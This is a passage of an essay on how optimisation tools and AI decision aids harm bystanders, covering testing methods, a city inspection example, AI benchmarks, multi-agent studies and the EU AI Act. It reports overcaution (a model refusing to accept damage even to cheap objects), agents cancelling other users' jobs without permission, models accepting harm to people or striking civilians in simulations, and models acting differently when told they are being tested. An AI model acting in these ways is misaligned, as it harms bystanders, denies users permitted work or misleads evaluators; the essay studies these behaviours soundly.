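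Who writes the formula also affects what goes into it. Laufer and colleagues imagine a company's board deciding what to do with its earnings. The board may put dividends for investors first if it has no union representatives, and spend more on pay if it does. Bystanders to a decision aid rarely have a representative among the people who write its formula.

The formula doesn't show whether harm to bystanders was left out carelessly or deliberately. A shirt company that picks the cheapest textile supplier may not know that the factory is dangerous, or it may know and leave safety out on purpose. An investigator needs other evidence, such as emails or meeting minutes, to tell which.

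Laufer and colleagues also warn against treating "optimal" as a justification. Almost any decision is optimal for some objective if the modeler narrows the options enough, and an institution can write the objective after it has decided. They recommend documenting how an institution uses optimization. For a decision aid, a useful record would name the people who chose the objective and list the harms they considered and left out.

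### Tools for the people affected

Penalties and limits are of little use if the institution doesn't want them. Kulynych and colleagues distinguish the provider's utility, or what it gains from the system, from social utility, the benefit to people and their surroundings. A provider that cares only about its own utility has no reason to reduce the harm it does to others. Overdorf and colleagues think providers should bear the cost of the harm they cause, for example through regulation and taxes. Where this doesn't happen, they want affected people to have tools of their own.

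Kulynych and colleagues call these tools protective optimization technologies. People change the information an algorithm receives, rather than the algorithm itself, so that it produces a better result for them when it next optimizes. Kulynych and colleagues treat this as a problem with two levels. The affected people look for the least burdensome change to the inputs that raises social utility, knowing that the system will respond by maximizing the provider's utility. Slowing a town's streets to keep Waze's drivers on the highway is one example. Uber drivers already do something similar when they turn off their apps together to create a shortage and push up fares.

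Kulynych and colleagues also simulated a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. They trained the model on 800 past applications from a German dataset and looked for people with little money in their accounts whom the bank had wrongly refused. In the simulation, a group of volunteers with similar characteristics takes out carefully chosen loans and repays them. When the bank retrains the model on these loans, the model should rate such applicants as less risky.

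Ten of these loans reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when the data also included 10 or 50 unrelated loans. But the bank also approved more people who wouldn't repay. This moved some of the harm to the bank and perhaps to the borrowers, since a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. The method also assumes that the volunteers know roughly what data the bank has, and that enough of them can afford to borrow.

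These tools are much less promising for people the state is pursuing. A family can't improve its chances with the IRS by filing false returns. In Gaza, according to the Israeli officers, changing phones often could raise a person's Lavender score, so trying to avoid the system could have made someone a target. Kulynych and colleagues also worry about arms races, in which the people with the most money and expertise would have the most effective tools.

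### Rules for AI models

The company that supplies an AI model can also protect bystanders, even if the institution using the model ignores them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the models behind its products should behave, including those that other companies use through its programming interface. The goals in the October 2025 version include preventing serious harm to "users or others" and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

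People outside the conversation depend on OpenAI to enforce the first of these goals. The company's rules include a chain of command, which sets out whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree. Bystanders can't give instructions, so they have no place in it. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That would rule out some of what engagement-driven feeds do, but the goal is still to benefit the user.

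Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses conflicts between users and other people more directly. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Claude is also meant to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how many people it would affect. This resembles estimating h(a), except that the model does it by judgment. Anthropic says the constitution covers its general-access models, and that some models it trains for specialized uses don't fully fit it.

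Such rules have no effect on most of the tools in these cases. PredPol's formula and Rotterdam's decision trees can't process written rules, and no developer trained them to weigh the interests of strangers. The rules matter more as institutions give language models the same work. Central Command used Claude through Maven, for example, though the public evidence doesn't show which rules applied or how they affected any target.

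Even a model that follows its rules may fail to detect the harm when it only ranks options. Suppose a benefits office asks a model to sort a spreadsheet of 500 claimants by how likely a letter is to lead to a correction. The office provides names, payments and past results, but doesn't disclose that it counts a missing reply as an error and stops the payments of anyone who doesn't reply. The request looks like ordinary office work, and each place on the list adds only slightly to any one family's risk.

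The rules would be more useful if the office listed the children in each household in the spreadsheet and explained in the instructions what happens when nobody replies. The model could then warn the office or suggest calling families first. But an office that has left this harm out of its objective may well leave information about it out of the spreadsheet too.

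## Testing for harm to bystanders before and after deployment

An institution that includes bystanders in its tool's specification must still test whether the tool harms them. Evaluators usually measure how often a tool is right and whether it errs equally often across groups. A tool can do well on both measures and still pick trivial cases and harm bystanders.

### A tool that passes the usual tests

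Suppose a city has 10,000 rental buildings, half of them north of a river and half south. Landlords have broken a housing rule in 1,200 of them. Most of these violations are minor, such as a missing notice, but 120 buildings have a serious hazard, such as a blocked fire exit. The city is deciding between two tools for choosing which buildings to inspect. Tool A ranks buildings by the chance of finding any violation per hour of work, and tool B by the chance of finding a serious hazard per hour. Tool B favors buildings that take two and a half times as long to inspect, so inspectors get through fewer. Buildings picked by either tool have eight households on average, and someone in each household misses a day of work to let the inspector in.

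| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 1,000 | 400 |
| Inspections that find a violation | 900 | 240 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 89% |
| Serious hazards found | 20 | 80 |
| Workdays tenants lose | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| Workdays lost per serious hazard found | 400 | 40 |

Accuracy here is the share of all 10,000 buildings that the tool classifies correctly, counting each building it picks as a predicted violation. The city would choose tool A if it went by accuracy and hit rate, but tool A finds a quarter as many serious hazards and makes tenants lose ten times as many workdays for each one it finds.

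Tool A also passes a standard fairness test. On each side of the river, it wrongly picks 50 of the 4,400 buildings without a violation and misses 150 of the 600 with one. But suppose the buildings it picks in the south have 12 households each and those in the north have four. Southern tenants then lose 6,000 workdays and northern tenants 2,000. The error rates don't reflect this difference because they are calculated per building rather than per household.

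Whether tool B is better depends on how many minor violations a serious hazard counts for. Leaving aside the lost workdays, tool A does more good if that number is below 12. Tool A also does less harm per unit of value if the number is below about 2.7. Few people would put the value of clearing a fire exit that low, but the city has to settle on a number before it can say which tool is better.

### Checking a random sample

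To fill in this table, the city needs to inspect some buildings at random, because the records of tool A's inspections cover only the buildings it selected. This requires a complete list of buildings and some of the inspectors' time.

Serious hazards are rare, so the sample has to be fairly large. In 200 random inspections, the city should expect to find 24 violations but only two or three serious hazards, and it has about a 9% chance of finding no serious hazards. In 2,000 inspections, it should expect to find 24 serious hazards. The city could use fewer inspections if it sampled more heavily where it suspects danger and weighted the results, as the IRS does in its random audits.

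A random sample misses whatever inspectors can't detect, and it measures harm to tenants only if someone also asks them about it. The inspections do some harm too, because tenants lose 1,600 workdays when 200 eight-household buildings are inspected.

Some actions, such as bombing houses, are too harmful to try at random. An army can instead take a random sample of the names its software proposes and research each one thoroughly before any strike. Israeli officers said their army checked a few hundred of Lavender's names this way. That check covered only whether the men were militants, so it didn't measure the risk to the families at home with them.

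### Selecting again under other objectives

Once the city has a random sample, it can use counterfactual selection. It makes three separate rankings of the sampled buildings, one by the chance of a violation, one by serious hazards per hour, and one by hazards minus harm to tenants. From the top of each ranking, it selects as many buildings as inspectors could visit in the same number of hours. It can then compare the hazards found, the workdays lost and the tenants affected across the three selections. If the selections contain mostly the same buildings, the choice of objective matters little.

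The city should do this once with the true results and once with predictions, as Elzayn and colleagues did for taxes. An objective that does better only with the true results won't help until the city can predict them. The city also has to test each model on buildings left out of its training data, or the predictions will look better than they are.

This test can't show how people would respond to a new objective. A landlord who expects inspectors to look for fire hazards may clear the exits or get better at hiding the hazards.

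### Reporting value and harm per action

An institution should report the average value of an action, the average harm, and the total harm divided by the total value alongside its hit rate. It should also report the worst cases, because an average of one lost workday per household could include a family whose landlord evicted them for complaining.

Measuring value requires checking whether landlords fixed the reported hazards. To measure harm, the city could phone tenants in 100 randomly chosen buildings a month after the inspection. This survey would probably underestimate the harm, because the tenants who suffered most may have moved away.

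A low ratio of harm to value doesn't make the harm acceptable. The ratio also stays the same if the city doubles its inspections and both the harm and the value double, so the city should publish the totals too.

### Comparing the tool with people and with chance

A tool that harms bystanders may still harm them less than the staff it replaces would. To find out, the city could have the tool and its inspectors each draw up a list, then choose at random which list to use each day without telling the inspectors which one they have. The Los Angeles police trial used much the same method for its patrol maps.

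Small agencies will struggle to get enough data. The city would need about 1,150 inspections from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share that find a serious hazard.

A third list, drawn at random, would show whether either method beats chance. Tool A finds a serious hazard in 2% of its inspections, compared with 1.2% of random ones, so despite its 90% hit rate, it is only slightly better than chance at finding the serious hazards the city cares about.

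This kind of comparison can miss harm from volume, for example when software makes checks so easy that an agency runs many more of them.

### Finding people with no row in the data

Some bystanders appear in other records an institution already holds. Tax returns list dependents, for instance, and benefit files often list everyone in the household. An agency can link these people to each case and count them.

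The city could measure what happened to tenants by comparing buildings just above and just below the tool's cutoff. The buildings that tool A ranks 990th and 1,010th should be nearly alike, but inspectors visit only the higher-ranked one. If tenants just above the cutoff miss more rent payments afterwards than tenants just below it, the inspections are probably the reason. Jabri's study of PredPol also compared squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that they weren't told to patrol.

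The result applies only to buildings near the cutoff. The method also fails when harm reaches everyone. If immigration arrests frighten a whole state, people just below the cutoff are afraid too, and the comparison shows no effect.

The quickest way to learn which harms to look for is to ask tenants, legal aid lawyers or local clinics. But collecting more data on families to protect them can intrude on their privacy, which was the objection to SyRI in the Netherlands. An independent statistics office could link the records and give the agency only the totals.

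### Checking again after deployment

A tool that passes every test before launch can still fail later. In Amsterdam's pilot, the designers corrected a bias on old applications, but the opposite bias appeared on new ones. Landlords may learn what attracts inspectors, and inspectors may come to trust the tool too much. If the tool learns from the results of inspections it prompted, the city also needs a correction like Ensign and colleagues' for places that officers visit more often.

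The city should therefore keep a small share of its inspections random for as long as it uses the tool. It should test again whenever it changes the software, the cutoff or the penalties. New penalties matter even if the predictions stay the same, because they change what happens to a family after a correct flag.

The city should also decide before launch what result would make it suspend the tool. For example, it could do so if tenants lose more than 100 workdays per serious hazard for six months in a row. If managers wait to set this limit until they see the numbers, they will find it easier to explain away bad ones.

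### Language models that weigh harm to others

Agencies now use language models for some of the work that scoring formulas used to do, and researchers have begun to test how these models treat people other than the user. Safety tests have traditionally measured whether a model refuses to produce dangerous or offensive text, but refusals are a poor measure of safety in a model that recommends actions.

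*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in the position of a manager with a target to meet, such as a high crop yield on a farm. The model has to choose between an option that meets the target but injures some of the farm's workers and an option that harms nobody but misses the target. The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios with harm to people and 1,012 control scenarios in which the option that meets the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects. The combined score is the harmonic mean 2HP / (H + P), where H is how often the model avoids harming people in the first set and P is how often it accepts damage to objects in the second.

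| Model | Avoided harming people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 22.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% | 58.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% | 12.8 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the control scenarios are still useful. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4 would look like the best manager in the table, even though it mostly avoided damaging anything at all. An agency could use the same method by giving a model the same list of benefit claimants twice, once with the children in each household listed and once with them left out. If the ranking doesn't change, the model is not taking the children into account.

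When Simhi and colleagues asked the models directly how harmful the options were, the answers matched people's judgments. The models identified the harm but gave it too little weight. Adding a line that stressed the goal's importance lowered some models' safety scores by ten points or more, so a manager who presses a model for results may also increase the harm it causes.

These scenarios state the harm outright, but real requests to rank cases rarely do. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a harder version, in which a model works through a simulated task and must infer the harm from the facts. The harms range from threatening to reveal someone's embarrassing mistake to switching off a hospital's patient monitoring for an hour.

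Some models protect bystanders better than they protect users. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants for smart glasses, using 2,902 harmful requests paired with short first-person videos. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave unsafe help with 50.1% of requests that would hurt the user, 42.2% of those that would hurt someone in view, and 43.3% of those that would hurt a specific person elsewhere. For Gemma 4 E4B, the figures were 62.9%, 50.7% and 47.8%.

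But these requests were harmful in themselves, and developers train models to refuse requests to hurt someone. A request to rank welfare claimants doesn't look harmful, so the results aren't evidence that models would notice harm to bystanders when it is a side effect of ordinary work.

### Simulated target selection

In Drinkall's (2025) *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, language models play six countries in an air war. Each country takes three actions in each of 14 turns, from a list of 30 that includes diplomacy and strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models and counted strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Every civilian or dual-use target has an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks. These averages range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

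| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |

Civilian strikes were rare even for Llama, given that each simulation allows up to 252 actions. Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically clear margin in the number of civilian strikes, but Llama was clearly more likely than either of the other models to make at least one. The models also chose strikes with higher expected death tolls as the war went on. The average per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a single-question test would have missed.

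Drinkall reports harm per strike, which is more useful than a count of refusals. But the simulation assigns no casualty figure to military targets, so a strike on a command bunker under an apartment block would add nothing to the measured harm. Such a score would mostly leave out the deaths that Israeli officers described in Gaza, of families killed along with a militant. The simulation doesn't assign the targets a military value either, so the results can't show harm per unit of value.

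*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring harm to people near a target. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and checked their recommended actions against rules written by experts in military law. Compliance ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force, which includes excessive harm to civilians near a legitimate target, made up 38% of the violations, compared with 27% for attacks on protected sites and 19% for indiscriminate attacks on civilians.

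Refusal rates were a poor guide to legal compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude complied more often. An army also has to test the exact version it plans to use. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B to run on weaker hardware, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%.

The compliance score shares a weakness with the hit rate, because it counts an unlawful strike that would kill two people the same as one that would kill 200. Three of the tested models also served as the graders, although they had to follow the experts' checklists. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests 21 models with 519 questions based on military doctrine. A model must be able to state the rules, but it could do so and still recommend a strike that breaks them.

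A larger problem for all these tests is that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

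The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 and changed which factor affected the models most. Without it, the chance of success, p(a) in the ranking model, had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims, represented by h(a), had the largest effect on 12. After adjusting for the lower scores, Chupilkin found that the models mostly gave less weight to success and did not clearly give more to civilians. Evaluators should therefore run tests both with and without signs that they are tests, and vary the harm to bystanders to see whether the answer changes.

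### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Testing one model at a time can miss harm that arises when several interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two arrangements in which several users need the same limited resource. In one, a single AI agent acts for all of them. In the other, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The table gives results for two of the models in three of the settings.

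| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows give the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. Every slot in the clinic is full, so an urgent patient can get in only by displacing someone with a routine appointment. Booking the urgent patient counts as a success only if the agent also finds the displaced patient a new time. A simple hit rate would have measured only whether the urgent patient got in.

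In the fourth setting, group bookings and food orders, a single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Some of these requests were about safety, such as a request to eat early because of medication.

A good group score can hide harm. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents canceled or cut back other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an evaluator who looked only at the group score would have rewarded it.

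When Paliskara and colleagues told the separate clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's. Most people who lost out in these tests were also users, so the displaced patients come closest to being bystanders.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a similar problem on simulated roads. A one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip made 50 GPT agents crowd onto one road, and their average trip rose from 64 minutes to 95. In a mixed group, 15 agents averaged 80 minutes and five people averaged 44. That group's overall average was 71 minutes, which is better than 95 but doesn't show how unevenly the delay fell. Ezaki and colleagues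 recommend that evaluations report who bears the burden.

### What the law requires

The most relevant legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk AI system. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, describe the specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how people will oversee the system, and plan what to do if the harm occurs. Banks that score borrowers and companies that price life or health insurance have the same duty. The assessment covers everyone the system is likely to affect, so a thorough assessment of a debt-collection tool would include the debtor's children.

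This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed it by passing amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as policing, migration and public services. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use.

The assessment may also become narrower in practice. The amended text from the Council of the EU (2026) lets an institution reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, which the EU's privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other campaign groups warn that some institutions may cite that document and skip the rest of the assessment. They say most data protection assessments concentrate on data security.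 That focus would be a particular problem for bystanders, who may not be in the data.

Institutions can also avoid the duty by how they classify a tool. The supplier of a system in a high-risk area may decide that its product isn't high-risk. It must register that decision, but EDRi notes that the public entry no longer has to give the reasons. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, but ELITE's official description keeps it out of that category.

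The AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include route-planning apps. The largest social media platforms have to assess the risks of their feeds under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

There is little evidence that impact assessments change decisions. The EU's new duty to conduct them has no record yet, and the other cases suggest that knowing about a harm isn't enough. Rotterdam wrote a test for bias and never used it. Australian officials had legal warnings about Robodebt and launched it anyway. But Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot, and the IRS cut its audits of low-income workers after research on the racial gap became public. In both cases, someone had measured the results and had published them or was likely to. Such results are harder to ignore than an unpublished assessment that predicts harm in general terms.

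### Cost, secrecy and harm that resists counting

Testing costs money, though often less than agencies fear. If the city gave 50 of tool A's 1,000 inspections to randomly chosen buildings, it should expect to miss less than one serious hazard every two years. But the hit rate would fall from 90% to 86%, so a manager whose budget depends on it has a reason to refuse.

Tests of language models can also take a lot of time and computation. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once in every arrangement takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A small welfare office couldn't do that for each new model, so suppliers or a public testing body would have to.

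Police and armies have a stronger objection, since publishing how a tool works could help people evade it. That is a good reason to keep the scoring rules secret, but not most totals, such as how many people officers stopped and released. An outside inspector can also examine the details in private. The EU, for example, will keep police and migration systems in a closed part of its database. The inspector would need original evidence such as body camera footage, because a judge in Oregon found that officers' own reports were unreliable. In war, an army may have to delay publishing some totals until doing so no longer endangers anyone, but it can count civilian deaths as they happen.

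Some harms are hard to count. A tenant's fear of losing the apartment doesn't convert naturally into workdays, and a precise-looking figure could mislead more than a plain description. Drinkall's estimate of 221 deaths from a strike on a residential area could mislead in this way because it doesn't account for warnings or the time of day.

Counting only some harms can also lead an institution to cause others, for the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom gave about bonuses. If the city starts counting lost workdays, inspectors may switch to evening visits, which don't make tenants miss work but keep their children awake. Evaluators could guard against this by interviewing a few tenants every year without a fixed list of questions.
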